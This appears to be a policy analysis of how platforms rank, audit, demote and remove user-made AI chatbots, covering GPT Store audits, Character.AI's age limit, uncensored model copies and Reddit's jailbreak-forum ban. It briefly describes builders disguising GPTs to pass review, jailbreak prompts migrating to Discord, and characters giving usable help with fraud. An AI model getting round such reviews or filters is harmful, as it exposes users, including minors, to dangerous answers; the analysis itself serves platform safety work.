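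Star ratings have the same weakness, and most GPTs had none in early 2024. A store that sorted by average rating would place a GPT with two five-star ratings above one that averages 4.7 from 2,000 people. The store could fix this by adding 50 imaginary four-star ratings to every GPT, which would lower the first GPT's average to 4.04 and the second's to 4.68. But users may still give a GPT a bad rating for refusing a request, and builders who already visit each other's GPTs to raise their counts could trade ratings too. YouTube uses likes and satisfaction surveys alongside clicks and viewing time.

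### Approval across groups

A ranking could also favour items that appeal to people with different tastes. On a character platform, the groups might be users who hide adult content and users who don't. The site could score each character by its approval rate in the group that likes it less. A character that 90% of one group and 20% of the other like would score 20, while one that 60% of both like would score 60. Characters whose only attraction is a lack of limits would probably do badly, but so would good horror and anything else written for a small audience. A creator would need fake accounts in both groups to game this score.

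The best evidence on this kind of ranking comes from a social media trial, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. The trial ran for six months around the 2024 US election and used a browser extension that changed feeds on computers but not on phones. On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small effect.

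One of the five replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. It had no significant effect on hostility by itself, and people spent less time on X. Two others significantly reduced hostility, one by adding news from reliable sources and the other by promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones. Promoting constructive posts without demoting toxic ones had no significant effect, so demotion may matter, although the difference between those two versions could be due to chance.

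Another trial, which covered about 20 million posts over two months, tested a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post extremely often (Northwestern University, 2026). Participants saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform about as much. In a store, limiting the most prolific accounts could also help against builders who mass-produce GPTs.

Stray and colleagues could not test how creators would respond, because the extension changed the feeds of only a few thousand readers. They expect larger effects if a whole platform changes its ranking, since creators would then have a reason to write more constructive posts. I think that's plausible, but the Italian data suggest some creators would just post more.

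### Hidden counts and random exposure

A character platform could also hide its popularity counts. Judging by MusicLab, this would weaken the effect of early luck, especially if the platform stopped sorting by popularity too. But users would lose a rough guide to quality.

Stores could rotate the items in their top lists. For example, a store could fill its 16 daily places at random from the 200 most-used items, so that each appears about one day in 12. This would spread attention, but the list would be just as permissive on average if the top 200 are as permissive as the top 16. It would also be easier to manipulate, because a creator who inflates an item's usage count would only have to get it into the top 200.

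A store could guarantee each new item a trial. If people load its front page a million times a day and the store reserves two places there for new items, it can show 2,000 of them 1,000 times each per day. The store could then rank items by chats per showing, which removes the advantage of age. After 1,000 showings each, an item that 3% of viewers try has about a nine in ten chance of outranking one that 2% try. Creators could get more than their share of trials by publishing many near-copies, so the store would have to limit trials per creator.

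Random exposure makes popularity depend less on luck, but it could also strengthen the pull towards permissiveness. If users prefer permissive characters and can recognise them from the listing, those characters will become popular sooner when fewer of their less attractive competitors succeed by chance. Random exposure therefore does little to counter a real preference for permissiveness unless the site also considers safety when deciding what to promote.

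### Safety scores in search

Wei and colleagues suggest using predicted safety in search and recommendations, so that users could hide all risky characters or only those likely to give unsafe answers on a particular subject. They built a classifier that predicts safety from each character's labelled traits, popularity and adult status, but they didn't test a new ranking.

They defined a character as "unsafer" if its unsafety score was at least one standard deviation above the mean, and as "safer" if its score was below the mean. They excluded the characters in between from both training and testing. If the scores follow a bell curve, the excluded group is about a third of all characters, and these are the hardest to classify.

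The best version of the classifier had an F1 score of 0.81 out of 1. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged characters that are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe characters that the classifier flags. For single subjects, the best F1 scores ranged from 0.56 for defamation to 0.75 for security threats. The training labels may partly explain these lower scores, because each character answered 50 questions across 16 subjects. That is about three per subject, too few to show reliably how a character behaves on any of them.

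False alarms become a serious problem when few characters are unsafe. Wei and colleagues don't give precision or recall separately, so this estimate assumes both are 0.81. If half the characters in the test were unsafe, the classifier wrongly flagged 19% of the safe ones. If about one in four was unsafe, as a bell curve would imply, it wrongly flagged about 6%. The table applies both rates to a site with 10,000 characters.

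| Unsafe characters | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged, at 19% | Share of flags that are right | Wrongly flagged, at 6% | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,620 | 1,520 | 52% | 480 | 77% |
| 500 | 405 | 1,805 | 18% | 570 | 42% |
| 100 | 81 | 1,881 | 4% | 594 | 12% |

The top row is closest to the character platforms in the study, because the definition makes roughly one character in six "unsafer". But that label is relative to the average character, which failed most of the test questions, so a character labelled "safer" may still be quite unsafe. Demoting the flagged characters would make the top of the list somewhat safer but still far worse than an ordinary chatbot. In the GPT Store in 2024, only about 0.27% of GPTs openly advertised misuse, so about 96% of the GPTs flagged by a classifier with the lower false-alarm rate would have been false alarms.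 That might be tolerable if a flag only moves an item down a few places or sends it to a human reviewer, but not if it hides the item.

The classifier's most useful inputs included whether a character was overweight. A site that used the classifier's predictions for ranking could push down harmless characters because of their weight. Creators could also get a better score by rewriting the public description without changing how the character answers.

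Asking the character itself test questions would be harder to game, but someone has to judge the answers. In *AICompanionBench*, Ren and Ebrahimi (2026) tested 20 language models as judges on 2,123 real conversations with Replika companions. The models could be effective at spotting explicit harm but were limited at spotting implied harm, such as some kinds of manipulation.

Wei and colleagues also propose showing creators the prediction while they write. Many may not realise that a cruel personality makes a character more willing to help with fraud, and some would probably fix this if they knew.

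### Objections from creators and platforms

Demotion can hide legitimate fiction and sexual content that adults have chosen to see. *Do Not Recommend* (Gillespie, 2022) describes how platforms have quietly adopted demotion for material they consider not quite bad enough to remove. A creator whose character stops getting chats may never learn why. Giglietto's study suggests this worry is realistic, since elected politicians lost far more views per post than fringe accounts did. The drop also began about ten months before the date Meta gave for introducing the policy worldwide.

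YouTube defended demoting videos by saying that they remain available to anyone who looks for them. That is a fair defense for a well-known channel, but not for a new writer who depends on the listings to be found. A better approach is for a platform to leave dark themes and sex out of the score, demote characters only for giving usable help with real crimes, and tell creators when it has demoted something. Adult characters would still be demoted more often than others, because they also gave more unsafe answers on subjects other than sex.

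Platforms can also let users decide, as Facebook has moved towards doing. According to Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines*, the company dropped its general guideline on borderline content in October 2023 and now personalises the ranking of such posts. In July 2025, it removed fourteen more guidelines, including one on content from repeat rule-breakers. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* says borderline posts are now less visible "for those who prefer not to see it". This respects adults' choices but puts much less pressure on creators, because they lose only the viewers least likely to engage.

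Platforms may also object that they would lose engagement. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, the alternative rankings reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. People reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly with the feeds that added news or challenged political stereotypes. The feed that demoted toxic posts had no significant effect on people's experiences.

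These results are encouraging, but reordering posts is a mild change compared with demoting the characters that people visit a platform for. Because a few characters get most of the chats, a company that demoted even some of the most popular ones could lose far more usage than these trials suggest. It could avoid some of that loss by making those characters safer without changing their ranking.

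## Do reviews, removals, age limits and bans work, or do they move the supply elsewhere?

Platforms can remove rule-breaking configurations quickly when somebody gives them a list, as OpenAI did in September 2024. But removing an item doesn't always end its use, because its creator can publish it again, other people may have copies, and users can go to another site. The best evidence on where people go comes from Reddit. After it closed some forums, many members left and total participation fell, but some groups that re-formed elsewhere became more extreme. It is unclear whether the same would happen with AI characters.

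All these measures are forms of gating, which means deciding what may be published or who may use it.

### Two reports to OpenAI

OpenAI relied on automated checks, human reviewers and user reports to find GPTs that broke its rules, but these missed many that were open about their purpose. Of the 1,804 misused GPTs that Shen and colleagues reported in September 2024, 1,316 (73%) were gone within two weeks. Removals had otherwise been fairly steady that year, and builders making their own GPTs private is unlikely to explain such a large jump right after the report. OpenAI was evidently willing to remove these GPTs once somebody had found them.

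Rodriguez and colleagues had a very different experience when they emailed OpenAI evidence from their own tests, including example conversations. Five days later, OpenAI replied with interest but asked them to report each GPT through a public form, which they considered unfeasible for so many. Two weeks after that, seven of the GPTs were gone, including ones that simulated romantic partners, helped students cheat or gave teenagers sexual guidance. The paper doesn't include the number of GPTs the team reported. If the team reported all 459 that failed its test, OpenAI removed about 1.5% of them.

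The form may explain part of the difference. At three minutes each, reporting 459 GPTs would take about 23 hours, which is possible once but hard to repeat every month. But the two lists also contained different kinds of GPT. Those on the first list openly advertised a forbidden purpose. The second study judged GPTs by their answers, and ordinary ChatGPT gave similar answers in most cases. OpenAI would struggle to justify removing a PDF reader for writing an essay that ChatGPT would also write. That reasoning doesn't apply to the virtual girlfriends, which OpenAI's rules explicitly prohibited.

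Few builders seem to have republished GPTs that OpenAI removed. Shen and colleagues found only five who made another misused GPT after a removal. One of them lost a GPT with "JAILBROKEN" in its name around July 31, 2024, and published another under almost the same name on August 3.

The true number is probably higher. The researchers matched builders by account, so someone who opened a new account would look like a new builder. They counted a replacement only if it advertised its purpose as openly as the original. Their data also ended in late October, only about a month after the big removal. In November, the team reported another 247 misused GPTs, though some of these may have been older ones that its first search missed.

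The number of GPTs removed is also a poor measure of how much use the removals prevented. Removing the one very popular GPT for evading AI detectors would have affected more conversations than removing a thousand typical misused GPTs.

Character.AI's screening had gaps too. Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that the site used a basic keyword filter to stop creators from entering slurs and profanity, but they still found a character whose description called it a paedophile. It was still there several months after they reported it. This single case doesn't show how the site handled reports in general.

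### What an automated audit costs and what it misses

Automated testing is cheap enough for a store to check every item before publishing it. Rodriguez and colleagues spent $10.06 testing 782 GPTs, or about 1.3 cents each, with $3.99 going to writing the questions and $6.07 to judging the answers. They estimate that a five-minute human review in the UK would cost about $1.25 in wages per GPT. At these rates, auditing all 755,297 GPTs in Shen and colleagues' dataset would cost about $9,700 with automated testing and about $944,000 with human reviewers.

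The $10.06 does not include the cost of generating the GPTs' own answers, which the researchers obtained through ChatGPT's website. The site allowed paid accounts 50 messages every three hours. At five questions per GPT, one account would need about ten days to test 782 GPTs and almost 26 years to test all 755,297. OpenAI would not face this limit, so it could run the audit far more easily than an outside group.

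Most of the savings also disappear if people have to check every GPT that fails the automated test. With 459 failures out of 782 GPTs, the test and the human checks together would cost about $584, only 40% less than having people review all of them.

A store could reduce reviewers' work by sending them only the GPTs that fail a question set the base model passes. In the comparison with GPT-4, reviewers would have received 34 of the 688 GPTs instead of all 382 that failed. But this would miss many virtual girlfriend GPTs, because ChatGPT also agreed to play that role when the researchers asked.

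A test before publication can also miss violations in other ways. Five direct questions can't show how a GPT behaves in a long conversation, so Rodriguez and colleagues describe their violation rates as a lower bound. Small differences in wording can also change the result. One cybersecurity GPT helped with a technical task or refused it depending on how the question described the situation.

A GPT can also change after it passes, if its builder edits it or OpenAI replaces the base model. At about a cent per test, a store could afford to repeat the test after every change it knows about. But the owner of an outside service can change what it sends to a GPT without editing the GPT, and the store may not know. This matters because misused GPTs that called outside services tended to answer more of their example questions than those that used no tools.

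Some of the danger may come from a GPT's links, and testing only its answers would not show where those links lead. Shen and colleagues found 446 GPTs associated with 50 web domains that security scanners had labelled as malicious, mostly for phishing or malware. Some builders also disguise their GPTs' purpose to get through review.

The same problems are likely to affect the plugins that are replacing GPTs. Plugins are designed to connect to other apps, so reviewers may learn even less from a single test about what users will eventually see.

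### Copies that survive a removal

A GPT runs only on OpenAI's servers, so nobody can use it once OpenAI removes it. The "uncensored" models on Hugging Face are files that anyone can download and upload again, so they provide the clearest data on what happens when an item is easy to copy.

10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models, which had 8,164 repackaged copies, or about 2.4 each. Other people made roughly 1,800 of those copies from one producer's 192 models, more than nine per model, while the remaining originals averaged just under two.

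10a Labs concludes that removing an original model does little to reduce its availability. This is plausible, since the copies are in other accounts and work without the original. But the researchers infer it from the number of copies, and did not track removed models to see which ones people could still get.

One account with 936 of the copies disappeared, which could have provided such a test. 10a Labs writes that these copies persist elsewhere but doesn't report how many it found. If other accounts had nearly all of them too, the disappearance made little difference. Otherwise, about 11% of all copies went offline at once, and removing a few large accounts could be quite effective, because three accounts had made over half of all copies.

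However, banning those accounts would also remove many other models. One of the three has published more than 26,000 models, and only a small share are uncensored. Hugging Face could remove just the uncensored ones, but it would have to identify them first.

Hugging Face also can't control the other places where people get these models. 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. Ollama, a separate service for downloading and running models, was mentioned in the documentation of 43% of the applications, while direct downloads from Hugging Face were mentioned in 14%. An AI model sorted the applications, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the gap is large.

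Of the 11,598 uncensored models that Lin and colleagues identified, 1,916 (16.52%) carried Hugging Face's "Not-For-All-Audiences" label. The researchers treat this share as a measure of the site's moderation, but it is a weak one because uploaders can add the label themselves and labelled models remain available. At the time, Hugging Face did not screen for such models in advance and relied on users to report them.

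Lin and colleagues also searched five other hosting sites and found 3,826 of the models (33%) on at least one of them. Most were on OpenCSG (2,473) or ModelScope (1,670). These sites had copied the models from Hugging Face to build their own collections, not in response to a ban. Removing the models from Hugging Face later would therefore leave at least a third of them available elsewhere. The real share could be higher, because the researchers searched for the original names and would have missed renamed copies.

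### Reddit's jailbreak forum

In December 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had over 229,000 members according to PiunikaWeb, a small technology news site. Reddit cited its Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of the site. PiunikaWeb reported that former members were filling up Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms. It gave no numbers, so we don't know how many people carried on elsewhere and how many lost interest. Many of the 229,000 may not have been active, since joining a subreddit takes only a click.

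The ban also removed a public popularity signal. On Reddit, anyone could see which prompts had the most votes, while many Discord servers require an invitation. Good prompts may now reach fewer people, which would weaken the selection that votes produced. But the prompts that do circulate might work for longer, because developers also have a harder time finding them.

### People who stay and people who leave

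Reddit's earlier bans give a better idea of what members do after a forum closes. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) summarises several studies of them. In 2015, Reddit closed FatPeopleHate, a forum that mocked fat people, and the racist forum CoonTown. Many of their users left Reddit, and those who remained used much less hate speech. A later study of 15 banned forums found that the effects varied considerably between forums.

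Reddit can also quarantine a forum, which puts it behind a warning and keeps it out of general feeds. Quarantines greatly reduced the number of new members but had little effect on how existing members behaved. Hiding a character from a platform's listings while leaving its page online could have a similar effect. Fewer people would discover the character, but its regular users would probably carry on as before.

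The results for people who leave are more mixed. When the communities of two banned or restricted forums, The_Donald and Incels, moved to their own websites, fewer people took part, but some features of their posts became more extreme. The move may have changed people, or the milder members may not have followed, which would make the average post more extreme even if nobody had changed.

Following the same people before and after a ban helps to separate these explanations. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a dataset of Reddit's interventions, does this for people who kept their usernames when they moved to Voat, a similar site with looser rules. The data can show whether these people's behaviour changed, but not how many people gave up the activity altogether, because someone who quit looks the same as someone who moved under a new name.

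Some groups also move more easily than others. FatPeopleHate and GreatAwakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory, both partly re-formed on Voat, but GreatAwakening was more resilient and its members were more likely to restore their old connections. A jailbreak forum may depend less on such ties, because its members mainly need prompts that work and one person can repost a prompt for everyone else.

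### What happened to Voat

Bans can also affect existing users of the site where the newcomers arrive. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) followed six Voat forums on ordinary subjects such as gaming, technology and funny pictures through four major Reddit bans between 2015 and 2020. The study used a language model to score how toxic each post and comment was.

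The number of regularly active users peaked at 11,267 in July 2015, just after the FatPeopleHate ban, then fell to between 2,000 and 3,000, so most of the surge was temporary. But toxicity in the six forums doubled over the period, and the group of established users shrank.

The newcomers changed the forums mainly through their numbers, as they made up 60% to 80% of active users in most periods. Few became prominent. In most months, fewer than 5% of them had as many connections as the best-connected tenth of established users. This could happen even more easily on a site that ranks characters by popularity, because a newcomer's chat counts as much as anyone else's. A large group of new users could change which characters rank highest without knowing anyone on the site.

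It is less certain that the bans caused the rise in toxicity. Tomašević and colleagues counted everyone who first posted after a ban as a newcomer, including people who had never used the banned forum. Voat advertised itself as a free-speech alternative to Reddit, so it might have attracted increasingly hostile users even without the bans.

Reddit's versions of the same six forums had about 158 times as many posts and comments as Voat's, so even a small improvement across Reddit could outweigh a doubling of toxicity on Voat, if all toxic posts do equal harm. But toxic posts among a small group of extremists encouraging one another can be more dangerous than the same number of insults spread over a huge site.

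### Character.AI's age limit

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. This is a much broader restriction than removing bad characters, because it also covers harmless ones.

The restriction probably affected many people. Kieserman and colleagues cite an estimate that 72% of American teenagers used an AI companion in the spring of 2025. They also suggest that school settings are especially common among Character.AI's most popular characters partly because of younger users. On Reddit, some users described skipping classes to chat or spending nearly all their free time on the site. Others were grateful for the site, and one said it had helped them move away from more harmful addictions.

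The researchers collected their data before the announcement, so it can't show whether the teenagers then stopped, lied about their age or went to another site. Kieserman and colleagues warn that users may turn to less regulated platforms if a site restricts its characters' answers too much, but they did not measure this. The concern is reasonable for teenagers too, because only two of 16 character platforms tested by Wei and colleagues had a lower unsafety score than Character.AI. A teenager who moved to another of these platforms would probably be less safe there.

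Character.AI's total number of users would not settle the question either, because a fall could mean that teenagers had left or that adults had lost interest. The company's bankruptcy in October 2026 makes later figures even harder to interpret.

### Laws that apply to every site

A law can reduce the incentive to switch sites because it applies to competing sites too. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. As signed, the law covers what happens in a conversation but not how a site ranks its characters.

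In an open letter in November 2024, the British regulator Ofcom said that when a site lets users make and share chatbots, what those chatbots produce counts as user-generated content under the Online Safety Act. A character platform therefore has duties similar to a social network's, including assessing the risk of illegal content. This addresses shared personas more directly than a rule about reminders does, because the site has to consider what its users publish.

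Australia's eSafety has gone further on age. In September 2025 it registered industry codes that require companion chatbots to protect children from sexual and self-harm material, starting in March 2026. It also demanded information from both Character.AI and Chub AI, which is important because dealing only with the best-known platform might send users to looser ones.

Enforcement may still be uneven. A large company with offices and investors has more to lose from a fine than a small site run anonymously from abroad. If only the large companies comply, a law that covers every site will have much the same effect as a restriction by one company.

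### Payment firms and app stores

Payment firms can pressure sites that regulators can't easily reach, because most sites need to collect money. Civitai lost its card processor in May 2025 in a dispute over explicit AI-generated content, and removed its models of real people the same month. But people who had already downloaded those models could still use them or upload them elsewhere.

Pressure from payment processors is also poorly targeted. A processor that objects to explicit content may cut off a site that hosts legal adult fiction but accept one whose characters explain how to commit fraud. A site could therefore satisfy its processor and still give as many dangerous answers as before.

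App stores have less control over character platforms. They can make a service harder to discover on a phone by setting an age rating or rejecting the app, but anyone who knows the web address can still use it in a browser.

### When does moving users make things worse?

Gating can reduce the total number of unsafe answers even if some users move to a laxer site. Whether it does depends on how many users move and how much laxer the other site is.

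As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people each ask ten dangerous questions a month on a site that answers half of them unsafely, or 5,000 unsafe answers a month. The site then bars 200 of these people. Some of the 200 move to a site that answers 80% of such questions unsafely, and the others stop asking.

| Share of barred users who move | Unsafe answers on the first site | Unsafe answers on the laxer site | Total |
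|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4,000 | 400 | 4,400 |
| 50% | 4,000 | 800 | 4,800 |
| 75% | 4,000 | 1,200 | 5,200 |

The total falls as long as fewer than 62.5% of the barred users move. If those who move ask twice as many questions as before, the limit drops to about 31%. The first site would report the same 20% improvement in every case, so we can't tell from its figures alone whether the policy worked.

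The fall in participation after Reddit's bans suggests that many people did not move, which is closer to the top row. Uncensored models are a harder case because someone who wants one can often find a copy on the same site.

Restrictions on character platforms could work, or they could move the supply elsewhere. Users can switch sites without bringing their friends, and a creator can paste the same persona into a new site in minutes. But people who move usually lose their chat history, and some may be attached to a particular character or to the way one company's model writes.

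The type of restriction probably also matters. Users annoyed by filters that interrupt romantic scenes have an obvious reason to try a laxer site, but they would have much less reason to leave over a filter that blocks only usable instructions for real crimes. Kieserman and colleagues suggest letting users hide characters made for intimate role-play, or adding content warnings like those on fan fiction sites. Those options would help people avoid unwanted scenes without driving away the people who want them, but they would not stop a character from explaining fraud.
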